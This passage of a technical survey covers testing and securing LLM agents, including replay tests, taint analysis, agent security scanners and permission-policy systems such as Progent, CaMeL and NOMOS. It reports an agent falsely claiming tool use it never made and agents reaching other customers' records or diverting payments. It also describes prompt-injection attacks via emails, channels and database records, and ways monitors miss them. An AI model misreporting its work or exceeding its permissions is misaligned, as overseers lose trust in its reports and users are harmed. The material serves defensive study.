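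Most of the 141 missed errors made no difference to the recorded case. For example, changing `<=` to `<` in the cap has no effect on a request for 4,471 dollars. None of the missed errors let the original unsafe action through. However, the experiment was small, with incidents only three steps long. A simulated model supplied the replies, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together.

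Replay becomes harder when new code makes the agent take different steps. If the new version looks up a delivery date that the old one never requested, the recording contains no answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends setting an explicit rule for such unmatched calls and resetting any simulated database between attempts. Chawla and Koul's software stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect when steps occur in a different order with the same counts.

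### Bugs that need both the model and the harness

Some faults appear only when a model gives a particular reply and the harness reacts to it in a particular way. For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 3,037 bug reports from Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI and identified 255 of this kind. In one, a model running in CrewAI used a tool for questioning a co-worker agent but left out the co-worker's name. The harness supplied an empty value for the name, the tool tried to read it as text, and the user received an unexplained Python error.

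The same kind of model reply can cause different symptoms in different harnesses, so testers cannot predict the symptom from the reply alone. When models supplied unexpected argument values, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reported cases. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model to let it retry, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops of repeated failure.

The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 bugs, was a silent error, where the agent seems to work normally but gives a wrong result without warning. In one Codex report, the model described starting a program, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting the network traffic. The harness had no record of these tool calls, and the user had never granted access to the tools. Silent errors are probably undercounted, because users don't report mistakes they don't notice.

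Users and developers often disagreed about where to fix these bugs. Users blamed the harness or submitted a change to it in 168 cases. Developers accepted a harness fix in 62 cases, attributed the problem to the model in 39, and joined the discussion without settling on either in another 116. Users and developers directly contradicted each other in only 19 cases. In one of those, Codex had overwritten a user's edits to a file. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying changes, but an OpenAI developer replied that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Testing a proposed check against a recorded model reply could make such arguments easier to settle, since both sides could see whether the check would have prevented the damage.

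### Testing without a correct answer

Silent errors are hard to test for because no simple test oracle can decide whether, for example, the agent answered an angry customer fairly and accurately. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

Metamorphic testing avoids part of the problem by comparing related runs instead of checking one run against a correct answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should preserve some property of the output or change it predictably. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends the method for language models because many of their tasks have no single correct answer. For the refund agent, a tester could rewrite "my teapot arrived in pieces" as "the teapot was already broken when I opened the box" and expect the same decision.

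Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how robust agents are to changes of this kind. They reword the user's request, reorder the fields in a tool's output, change date formats and simulate tool failures, then compare success rates with and without the change. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

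A single broken relation proves a bug when a metamorphic test calls `allowed` directly, but it proves little with a live model, whose two replies might have differed anyway. The tester therefore has to compare rates. If the agent refunds 270 of 300 customers who use the first wording and 240 of 300 who use the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison measures what the agent tends to do, and it can miss a consistent mistake, such as refunding everyone, because the rates for both wordings would be the same.

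### How many live runs are enough

Suppose the refund agent breaks the shop's policy in 2% of conversations. The probability that a tester sees no violation in n independent conversations is 0.98 to the power n:

```
0.98^50  ≈ 0.36
0.98^149 ≈ 0.049
```

A tester who runs 50 conversations therefore has a 36% chance of seeing no violations. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs to run 149.

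If n conversations produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05. Fifty clean conversations therefore rule out only rates above about 6%. To support a claim of one violation in a million, the tester would need about three million clean conversations. Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty for aircraft software. The tester also learns little about other complaints from fifty runs of the same complaint about a teapot.

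Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs. Suppose a new prompt has lowered the success rate from 90% to 85%. If the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs for each version is about:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × (0.90×0.10 + 0.85×0.15) / (0.90 - 0.85)^2
  ≈ 680
```

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars. At those prices, 1,360 runs would cost between 6,800 and 20,400 dollars. He suggests three verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive) so that a team with too few runs to tell doesn't have to choose between pass and fail.

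Bhardwaj also applies Abraham Wald's sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a wrongful-refund rate of 1% from one of 5%, with a 5% risk of error either way. The tester keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each clean conversation changes the score by ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041, and each wrongful refund changes it by ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.94 and fails if it reaches 2.94. It passes after 72 clean conversations in a row, and it fails if two of the first eight conversations end in wrongful refunds. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%.

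Many published comparisons use far less evidence. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve unchanged setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely next piece of text. Small differences in hardware arithmetic and in how servers group requests can still change a choice, and the rest of the run may then be quite different.

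Some agents vary more than this. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran Codex three times on tasks that involve finding the cause of a system failure. Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% with a weaker model, but between 86.7% and 87.8% with a stronger one. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a statistical test on one run of each agent can correctly describe those two runs but can't establish that one agent is better, because a single run doesn't show how much an agent's score varies.

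An average success rate can also hide how consistent an agent is. If an agent succeeds on each attempt independently with probability 0.9, the probability that it succeeds on all of eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. An agent that always handles nine kinds of complaint and always mishandles a tenth kind can also average 90%, but it would succeed on every attempt at the first nine.

Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had that same chance of success, the agent would solve only about 0.5% of them five times out of five. It actually solved 15.5% all five times and 52.9% at least once. Its score therefore reflected both dependable skill and luck, which only repeated runs of the same tasks could separate.

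### Checking the route as well as the result

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a broken teapot. The agent opens two other customers' orders before finding the right one, then refunds the correct 80 dollars. A test that checks only the final reply and the payment would pass, but one that checks the trace for lookups of other customers' orders would fail.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, built a benchmark for problems of this kind. The lead authors are at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with a co-author at Microsoft Research. The benchmark has 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and online shopping, mostly for teams of agents that share the work. Each task comes with a list, hidden from the agents, of tools and records they should not use. Separate logs record every tool call, data access and message between agents. After the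 run, a program compares the logs with the list, so the audit doesn't rely on the agents' own account of what they did.

Agents that completed more of their tasks tended to break more rules. Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, scored 0.74 out of 1 for completing tasks but 0.34 for staying within its boundaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. Most agents chose sensible tools but applied them to the wrong records, as in the teapot example. The harness also affected the scores. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 for boundaries in OpenClaw and 0.34 in Codex, where it completed more of the work but took many more actions.

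These boundary scores are not rates of harmful behaviour, because the benchmark also penalises some tool use that was only unnecessary, and the agents had to infer limits that nobody had shown them. Single agents also did much better than teams. Still, the results show that a benchmark which grades only final answers can rank agents in nearly the opposite order from one that checks their actions.

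A trace check shows what the agent did in one run, provided the log is complete. Checking several hundred runs also shows how often the agent behaves that way. A trace check could catch Codex's false claim that it had inspected network traffic, because software can compare the model's claims with the log of tool calls. It can't catch a violation that nobody has written a rule for.

### After the model or the prompt changes

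If someone deletes the sentence "Refund damaged goods only" from the refund agent's prompt, every scripted test still passes, because the fake model returns the next reply on its list regardless of the context. Replays with recorded model replies pass for the same reason. These results are still good evidence that the code blocks a refund of 100.01 dollars, but they provide no evidence about the prompt.

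Scripted tests also still pass after a switch to a new model, but that model may send replies that no script includes. In one of LangChain's most discussed bugs, the program crashed when users connected a model that answered in ordinary sentences, because the parser expected labels such as "Thought" and "Action". Developers can reduce this risk by collecting replies from a new model and adding the unusual ones to their scripts.

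Rates from live runs don't carry over to a new model, so a shop that ran 149 clean conversations with the old one has to repeat them. The old results are still useful for comparison if the test customers, tools and database haven't changed.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, looked for cheaper ways to do this retesting. One method sorts tasks into categories and takes some from each. For one coding agent, running 100 selected tasks instead of 500 cut the cost from $225 to $47 and estimated the success rate to within 0.8 percentage points. Another method uses a separate model to pick the tasks that look hardest. The agent failed 53% of these tasks, compared with 27% of tasks chosen at random. This method suits a developer who wants to find faults quickly, but its failure rate would badly overstate the rate for the whole benchmark.

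Running fewer tests in this way is safer for estimating an average success rate than for detecting a rare violation. If the shop ran only 30 of its 149 conversations, chosen at random, an agent that breaks policy in 2% of conversations would have a 55% chance of showing no violations.

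## What static analysis and security review find in agent code

A live test reveals a flaw only if the model produces a reply that triggers it. Static analysis looks for the flaw in the code, so it can find paths that no test run has taken. One of its main uses in security is taint analysis, which follows data that an outsider can influence, called tainted data, through the program. A source is a place where tainted data enters, like a search box on a website. A sink is an operation that could do harm with it, like a database query. A sanitizer is code that makes the data safe before it reaches a sink. The analyser reports the paths it finds from a source to a sink that don't pass through a sanitizer.

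On a conventional shop website, for example, the code might insert a customer's search text directly into a database query. A customer could then type a database command into the search box, and the database would run it. The usual sanitizer is a parameterised query, which sends the text separately so that the database never treats it as an instruction.

In an agent, the model's output is also a source, because anyone whose text the model reads may influence what it writes. The most dangerous sinks are shells, databases and interpreters, since they execute text as instructions. Conventional sanitizers don't always suit these sinks. For example, if the agent's job is to write database queries, the whole query comes from the model, so a programmer can't separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

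### One email through the refund agent

Suppose the shop passes customers' emails to the refund agent. An analyser could follow one email to a payment like this:

```
message                   source: the customer wrote it
context = [..., message]  tainted
reply = model(context)    tainted, if taint passes through the model
call  = parse(reply)      tainted: order_id, amount, payee
allowed(call)             sanitizer for some of the arguments
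execute(call)             sink: issue_refund
```

The check in `allowed` caps the amount but lets negative values through. It also makes the payee safe by requiring it to match the payment method on the order. But no code checks whether the order belongs to the person who wrote the email, so the order number is still tainted when it reaches `issue_refund`. A customer could therefore trigger a refund on a stranger's order. The money would go to the stranger's card, so the customer would gain nothing, but the shop could lose up to 100 dollars.

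An analyser usually will not work this out unless someone specifies which checks count as sanitizers, and for which arguments. The trace also depends on the model call. An analyser can follow data through `parse` by reading its code, but no readable code connects the email to the model's reply.

### Model output that reached an interpreter

In 2023, security researchers reported that LangChain's component for arithmetic questions passed the model's output to a Python function that executes code. Anyone who could influence the question might therefore run their own code on the server. The flaw has a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10 in the public record. Another LangChain component, PALChain, had the same kind of flaw.

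*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) described a similar problem in LangChain web applications that use databases. An attacker's question could lead the model to write a harmful query, which the application then ran. The attacker could also leave text in a database record that took effect when another user's question caused the chatbot to read it.

Researchers then began to automate the search for vulnerabilities. LLMSmith (2024) combined light static analysis with test prompts. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports that it found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. AgentFuzz (2025) generates prompts and runs the agent to see whether untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation.

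### Analysers built for agents

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner for agents written in Python. The scanner's sources include model output, function parameters and web requests, and it gives each finding a confidence score. A dangerous operation starts at 0.90 inside a tool, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function, because models supply the arguments of tools. If the scanner finds signs of a sanitizer, it multiplies the score by 0.20. A finding in a tool would then drop to 0.18, and the scanner hides anything below 0.30. It accepts a type check as one of these signs. That makes sense for a number, but harmful and harmless shell commands are both text, so a type check could lead the scanner to hide a real flaw.

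Agent Audit also looks for exposed passwords and for risky settings in MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. On a benchmark of 42 flaws in 22 code samples, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose analyser, found 10 with no false alarms. The comparison favours Agent Audit, because its developers also built the benchmark and 22 of the flaws involve credentials or MCP settings. Semgrep found almost none of these. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it could lose track of the customer's email at `execute`, where the data passes into other code.

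In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, using real flaws from 446 security advisories for OpenClaw, a large agent. Their tool, ClawAudit, adds rules about agents to the general-purpose analysers Semgrep and CodeQL. They wrote the rules from advisories published before April 2026 and tested them on 217 later ones. The added rules raised the share of later flaws found from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. In the full collection, Semgrep's standard rules caught none of 15 flaws involving symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files, while the expanded set caught 13.

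The scoring was generous, however, because a flaw counted as found if the analyser reported anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix it. When the researchers scanned all of OpenClaw's current code, the Semgrep version produced 3,473 findings and the CodeQL version 3,756. They checked 25 from each, and only 3 in each sample matched the pattern that the rule was meant to detect. The other 88% were false alarms, so ClawAudit probably flagged some of the files in the earlier test for unrelated reasons. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, such as one that looks for a sandbox switched off by default.

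OpenClaw's size also caused problems for CodeQL. Of the 104 standard queries, 21 had not finished running on its 16,433 files after four hours, including the one for command injection.

### Loops without a limit

An analyser can also find that the refund agent's loop has no maximum number of turns and stops only when the model replies without a tool call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such loops, which can run up large bills or repeat an action many times. The detector maps how model calls, tools, retries and other agents lead to one another. It then looks for cycles that include a costly operation and checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

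The detector reported 74 such loops in 6,549 Python projects. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, so about 8% of the reports were false alarms. One confirmed loop was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. Whenever the model returned an empty reply, the program added a message to the context and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

This low rate of false alarms depends on a language model. The static stage produced 340 reports, 272 of them false, and GPT-5.5 then removed all but 6 of the false ones. In two repeat runs, the static stage produced the same 340 reports, but GPT-5.5 also discarded 4 real loops in one run and 8 in the other. Other models discarded between 14 and 27 real loops. Hou and colleagues also found 7 real loops that their detector had missed, by checking reports from a coding agent and from a model that read the files one at a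 time.

### Flaws that span several tools

An agent might search the web for a software fix, download a file, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's file run on the user's computer. A reviewer who examines one tool at a time could miss this risk.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts from tools that contain dangerous operations and works backwards to other tools whose results could reach them, including through saved files and database records. It then runs the live agent, revises the prompt until the agent calls the tools in that order, and checks for a harmful effect. In 20 applications with 998 tools, it confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool. A manual check of 200 tool sequences found 183 entirely correct.

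In live runs, the agent followed the intended sequence only 27% of the time with an initial prompt and 95% with a revised one, so the code alone is a poor guide to how likely a behavior is. The confirmed flaws are therefore good evidence of what these agents can do when a determined tester chooses the prompts, but not of how often ordinary users would encounter them.

Researchers also disagree about what to call a vulnerability. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) located 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent projects and found a possible path from an outside input to 41% of them. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting a decision, and 20 did not qualify because of existing protections or the tool's intended use. The 22 were not a random sample, so they don't give a general rate of false alarms. But some of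 the 365 flaws that Wu and colleagues count might not meet Cui's standard, which also considers who can reach the operation and what they are authorised to do.

### What passes through the model

Every taint analysis of an agent needs an assumption about whether taint passes through the model. If the analyser assumes that none does, it stops tracking the customer's email at `model(context)` and misses the flaw with the order number. If it assumes that all taint passes through, every tool call is tainted from the first email onwards, even a lookup of the customer's own order. The analyser would then report that customers can influence refunds, which is true, but the agent is designed to let them do so.

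*Sightline* (2026) measured how often the second assumption is wrong for individual model calls. In code from 2,103 groups of related repositories, 12% to 14% of the pieces of text that programs insert into prompts did not reach the model's output, so the assumption is usually correct for one call. In an agent, though, taint accumulates because the context keeps earlier messages and results. Some influence is also nearly harmless, as with the yes-or-no answers in the map-reduce pattern.

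Another option is to ask a language model to judge each case. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the source code, the prompt and the model's output, and asked whether an attacker's text could reach a particular dangerous operation. GPT-5.5 was right in 69.4% of the cases where it answered yes, but it missed about 61% of the real paths.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the influence of untrusted text in traces instead of source code. After an agent takes a sensitive action, the paper's system, NeuroTaint, compares the action's arguments with untrusted text that the agent read earlier. It checks for a unique marker planted in that text, then for copied wording, then for similar meaning. If it finds no match, a language model judges whether the agent would have acted the same way if the untrusted text had been replaced with something neutral.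 NeuroTaint also saves its labels alongside the agent's memory, so it can connect a document the agent read with a report it wrote three days later.

The refund agent shows why comparing text isn't enough. The order number, amount and payee may all come from the shop's database, so the refund may contain none of the words in the customer's email, even though the email caused it.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written, half of which contained a real influence to find. It raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 influences. FIDES, an earlier system that relies on labels and known paths between tools, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92. The scenarios match the kinds of influence NeuroTaint was designed to find, and the systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks of unsafe actions. When the researchers switched the agent's model from GPT-4.1 mini to Claude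 Opus 4.6, the share of influences NeuroTaint detected fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. This is at least partly because the stronger model more often resisted the planted text, leaving nothing to detect, while the answer key still recorded what each scenario was meant to produce.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in everyday use, where presumably far fewer than half of all runs contain a harmful influence. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless scenarios. If one run in 1,000 contained a harmful influence and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 100,000 runs would produce about 94 correct alarms and 8,000 false ones.

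Even with perfect tracking, an auditor reviewing refunds needs a rule about which influences are acceptable, because an honest customer's email causes a refund in the same way as a dishonest one's.

### Old defects and persuadable models

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components used in AI software. Five researchers worked out how an attacker would exploit each flaw. They set aside 2,772 records as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116 flaws, 75 could be exploited without any involvement of the model, for example by using an ordinary request to read files outside a permitted folder. The other 41 needed the model, and they fall into five classes:

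| What happens to the model's output | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The program runs it as code or as an expression | 20 |
| A database runs it as a query | 7 |
| It selects a tool or supplies the tool's arguments | 7 |
| A web page displays it as active content | 4 |
| A parser or handler trusts it | 3 |

These numbers support the code-first view, since most of the 116 flaws belong to classes that reviewers knew long before agents existed. The most common class in OpenClaw's advisories, authorisation bypass, is also old and accounts for 77 of the 446. A well-behaved model offers little protection against such defects. One OpenClaw flaw, for instance, allowed the program to write a secret into an error message. Many of the 41 model-dependent flaws also have an identifiable defect in the code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a conventional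 weakness rather than creating the weakness.

However, vulnerability databases mostly list defects that a developer can patch. If a customer persuades the refund agent to issue a refund for an undamaged teapot, the shop is unlikely to file a vulnerability report. The records therefore can't show what share of the harm caused by agents comes from their code.

Reviewers also need to know what a program is supposed to forbid. ClawAudit's better version found only half of the flaws caused by missing blocklist entries, because the code looks the same whether or not the list is complete.

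Flaws that need a model give some support to the model-first view. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of these flaws were rated critical, a much larger share than among conventional flaws. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attacked one web application with seven models and found that success rates varied widely. The application's code made the attacks possible, but a static analyser would have produced the same report for all seven models.

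The most useful evidence for the containment view comes from a test in which Ma and colleagues asked coding agents to fix the flaws in their collection. On average, the agents fixed 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model, about 11 percentage points less than for the other 75. They often tried to filter the model's output instead of restricting the operation that used it. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, a query written by the model could make the database create files. One coding agent blocked queries containing certain words, which also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous action, however the model phrased the query.

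A reviewer can check a repair like this without knowing anything about the model. The shop could similarly fix the flaw with the order number by making its payment service reject refunds on orders that don't belong to the customer.

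## Permission policies and what can be proved about them

The shop could extend `allowed`, which already checks the cap and the payee, with its rule about whose orders the agent may refund. After a year of such additions, the function might be so long that mistakes in it are hard to spot. With a policy language, the shop writes the rules outside the program as short statements in a fixed form, and a small checker applies them to every tool call. People can then read the rules without reading the harness, and other programs can analyse them.

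Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source, is one such language. As *AutoCedar* (2026) describes it, a Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that limits who may do what to which resource, and optional conditions. Slightly simplified, two rules for the refund agent might be:

```
permit (principal, action == issue_refund, resource)
when   { context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= 100
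         && context.payee == resource.payment_method }

forbid (principal, action == issue_refund, resource)
unless { resource.customer == context.verified_customer }
```

The resource here is the order. The context holds the other facts the harness supplies, including the amount, the payee and the customer whose identity the shop has confirmed.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar language designed for agents. For each tool call, Progent first checks the rules that forbid uses of that tool, and blocks the call if one applies. Otherwise it allows the call only if a rule permits it. A refund of 100.01 dollars fails because no rule permits it, and a refund on a stranger's order fails because the forbidding rule is checked first. Progent also blocks any tool that has no rule, which is the fail-safe default that `allowed` lacked.

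Cedar can also check the rules before they run, against a schema listing the application's types, attributes and actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes generating this schema automatically from an agent's tool definitions. The check would catch a misspelled attribute, but not a $1,000 cap that should have been $100.

### Policies that change during a task

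A personal assistant needs different permissions for each task, so Progent uses a language model to write a policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent gathers information. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the initial policy permits only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the model proposes permission to read email and post to Slack. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose permission for that too.

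Progent passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could make a logical formula true. The formula is:

```
there is a call c such that the new policy permits c
                        and the old policy refuses c
```

If the new policy permits no call that the old one forbids, the change only narrows the policy and takes effect automatically. Lowering the refund cap to 50 dollars meets this condition. Raising it to 150 dollars needs approval from a person or a preset rule, because the new policy would permit a refund of 120 dollars that the old one forbids. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow without approval, even if planted text has completely fooled the model that writes the policy.

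Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data of banking, messaging, travel and office agents. But Shi and colleagues had set the approver to accept every expansion in that test, so the result is evidence that the model wrote good policies, not that the solver's guarantee stopped attacks. Yu and colleagues later ran Progent on the banking tasks with a smaller model, and sixteen attacks (5.6%) succeeded. Twelve of them involved one of two requests to pay a bill, such as "pay the bill, like last month". Neither request names an account, so a policy written from the request can't specify the recipient.

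Under this arrangement, an auditor can review the comparison procedure in advance but not the rules for a given run, which do not exist until the user has typed the request.

### History, quotas and origins

Two refunds of 90 dollars on one order would both satisfy the Cedar rules above, because each rule considers a single call. Developers often want more than that. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and found rules about the order of actions, such as not committing code before running the tests, in 90% of the repositories they analysed. To enforce such rules, the checker has to remember earlier calls. A refund policy with memory might be:

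```
permit issue_refund
when amount > 0
 and payee == order.payment_method
 and the warehouse has recorded damage to this order   # history
 and refunded(order) + amount <= 100                   # quota
 and order_id came from list_my_orders                 # origin
```

The history condition enforces the rule about damaged goods only if a warehouse worker does the recording. The quota blocks the second 90 dollars. The origin condition requires the agent to take the order number from a tool that lists only the confirmed customer's orders, so a number from an email doesn't qualify, even if it is real.

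A quota also needs a rule for failures. If the connection drops during a payment, the shop may not know whether the money left. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that deducts from the quota before the tool runs and never restores the deduction. This prevents double payments, but a customer whose refund fails for a technical reason has to wait for a person to sort it out.

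### Labels, and a plan that untrusted text can't change

Information-flow control extends the idea of origin to all the data in a system. Each value carries a label, and when a program combines values it also combines their labels. An Agenra label consists of a sensitivity level s, a set of categories C such as "credentials", and a trust mark t, and two labels combine like this:

```
(s1, C1, t1) + (s2, C2, t2) = (max(s1, s2), C1 ∪ C2, t1 and t2)
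```

A summary of a confidential, trusted report and a public, untrusted web page is therefore confidential and untrusted. A rule that only public data may be emailed out would block the summary. Unless some operation can lower a label, nothing derived from the report could ever leave. In Agenra's main example, a function called `Sanitize` keeps only approved fields and marks the result public, even if some secrets remain.

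Labels have the same trouble as taint analysis when one model reads everything, because a single untrusted email marks all its later output. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, avoids this with the dual-model pattern, in which the model that plans never sees untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that this privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. To tell Bob about a meeting, it might write:

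```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email    = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to find the address. Planted text in the channel can't add a step, but it could cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy function checks those labels before each tool call. The policy function can block sending anything to an address that came from the channel.

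*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, but performance is comparable for only some models. According to Yu and colleagues, the share of tasks completed in CaMeL's own evaluation fell by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

CaMeL's policies consider one call at a time, but since the plan exists before anything runs, another program can check all of it. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker, which examines every path through them. One of their rules, for an agent that handles security alerts, is that every ticket it opens must eventually be closed:

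```
Always( open(ticket) => Eventually( closed(ticket) ) )
```

If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the model revises the plan. The conversion treats a loop as if it could stop after any number of iterations, so the checker may reject a safe plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python's dynamic types and exceptions make it difficult to get strong guarantees from static analysis, even with a restricted subset of the language.

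CaMeL and Progent both treat the user's request as trusted. The shop can't, because its user is the customer, so it would have to write the plan itself and treat everything the customer types as data.

### From a written policy to working rules

Most organisations already have policies in plain language, and a language model can translate them into rules. NOMOS (Yu et al.) studies what goes wrong when a program enforces those rules exactly as written.

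NOMOS splits a policy document into clauses and has a model turn each one into candidate rules. For each rule, the model can only pick a condition from a fixed list, such as "the order has not been delivered", and name the tools that the condition should block. People write the code behind each condition beforehand. The model generates the rules five times, and NOMOS keeps those that a majority of the attempts produce. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed.

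Yu and colleagues tried this on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of each conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool.

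NOMOS finds such defects without a solver or another model. It keeps a table of which tools can satisfy each condition, and removes those tools from the list that the condition blocks. Similar lookups catch the other defects:

| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline (of 79) | Retail (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the customer's approval for harmless lookups | 5 | 0 |
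| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool without naming any | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After repairs, votes and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

These checks examine a rule's structure but not its meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time agents should send them. The rule passed every structural check. NOMOS caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

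### What the rules prevented, and what they cost

On the airline tasks, 234 of the 353 state-changing calls by an unguarded agent broke the policy, or 66.3%. With the gate, 3 of 116 did, or 2.6%. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of hand-written rules, because checking the calls against the rules the gate enforces would have produced a perfect score. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the policy, in which each action needs its own "yes" from the customer. If one "yes" can cover several announced actions, the drop is from 36.8% to 2.6%. The agent also completed more tasks with the gate, 47.6% compared with 39.2%, though a difference of that size on single attempts could be chance.

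In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Just over half of the remaining violations involved two clauses, one of them about where a refund may go, that NOMOS had never turned into rules. The hand-written rules had also allowed a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. After an audit exposed this, Yu and colleagues added two rules to the set they used to measure violations, and the measured rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to the reported 6.9%, although the agent and the gate had not changed.

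Yu and colleagues then tested the gate on AgentDojo, both with planted instructions and without:

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, already knowing what the attacks were. Their main rule is that the agent may act only on recipients, links and files that the user has named. Payments may also go to earlier recipients. In banking, the rule lowers the agent's performance by an amount small enough to be chance. It badly hurts the Slack agent's performance, because Slack users ask for things like a summary of the article that Bob posted. The user didn't name that link, so the rule blocks it just as it would block a link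 that an attacker posted.

The zero for banking also excludes payments that the agent diverted to people in the account's history, which the policy permits. With a Llama model, the agent did this in 11 of 140 trials and paid out $41,250, most of it in four payments of $10,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question. In a travel task, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the policy also permitted.

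Hand-written rules contain mistakes too. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four checks for the same airline tasks and raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. All of one check's refusals were correct, but only 5% of another's were. A NOMOS rule and a hand-written rule both refused cabin upgrades on basic-economy bookings, which the airline's policy allows.

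### How a wider permission can break a task

Rules with quotas can go wrong in a way that nobody would notice by reading them. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. Agenra's monitor searches its grants in order and charges the first that matches and has something left. A developer then widens grant 1 to cover either file:

```
              original grants        after the change
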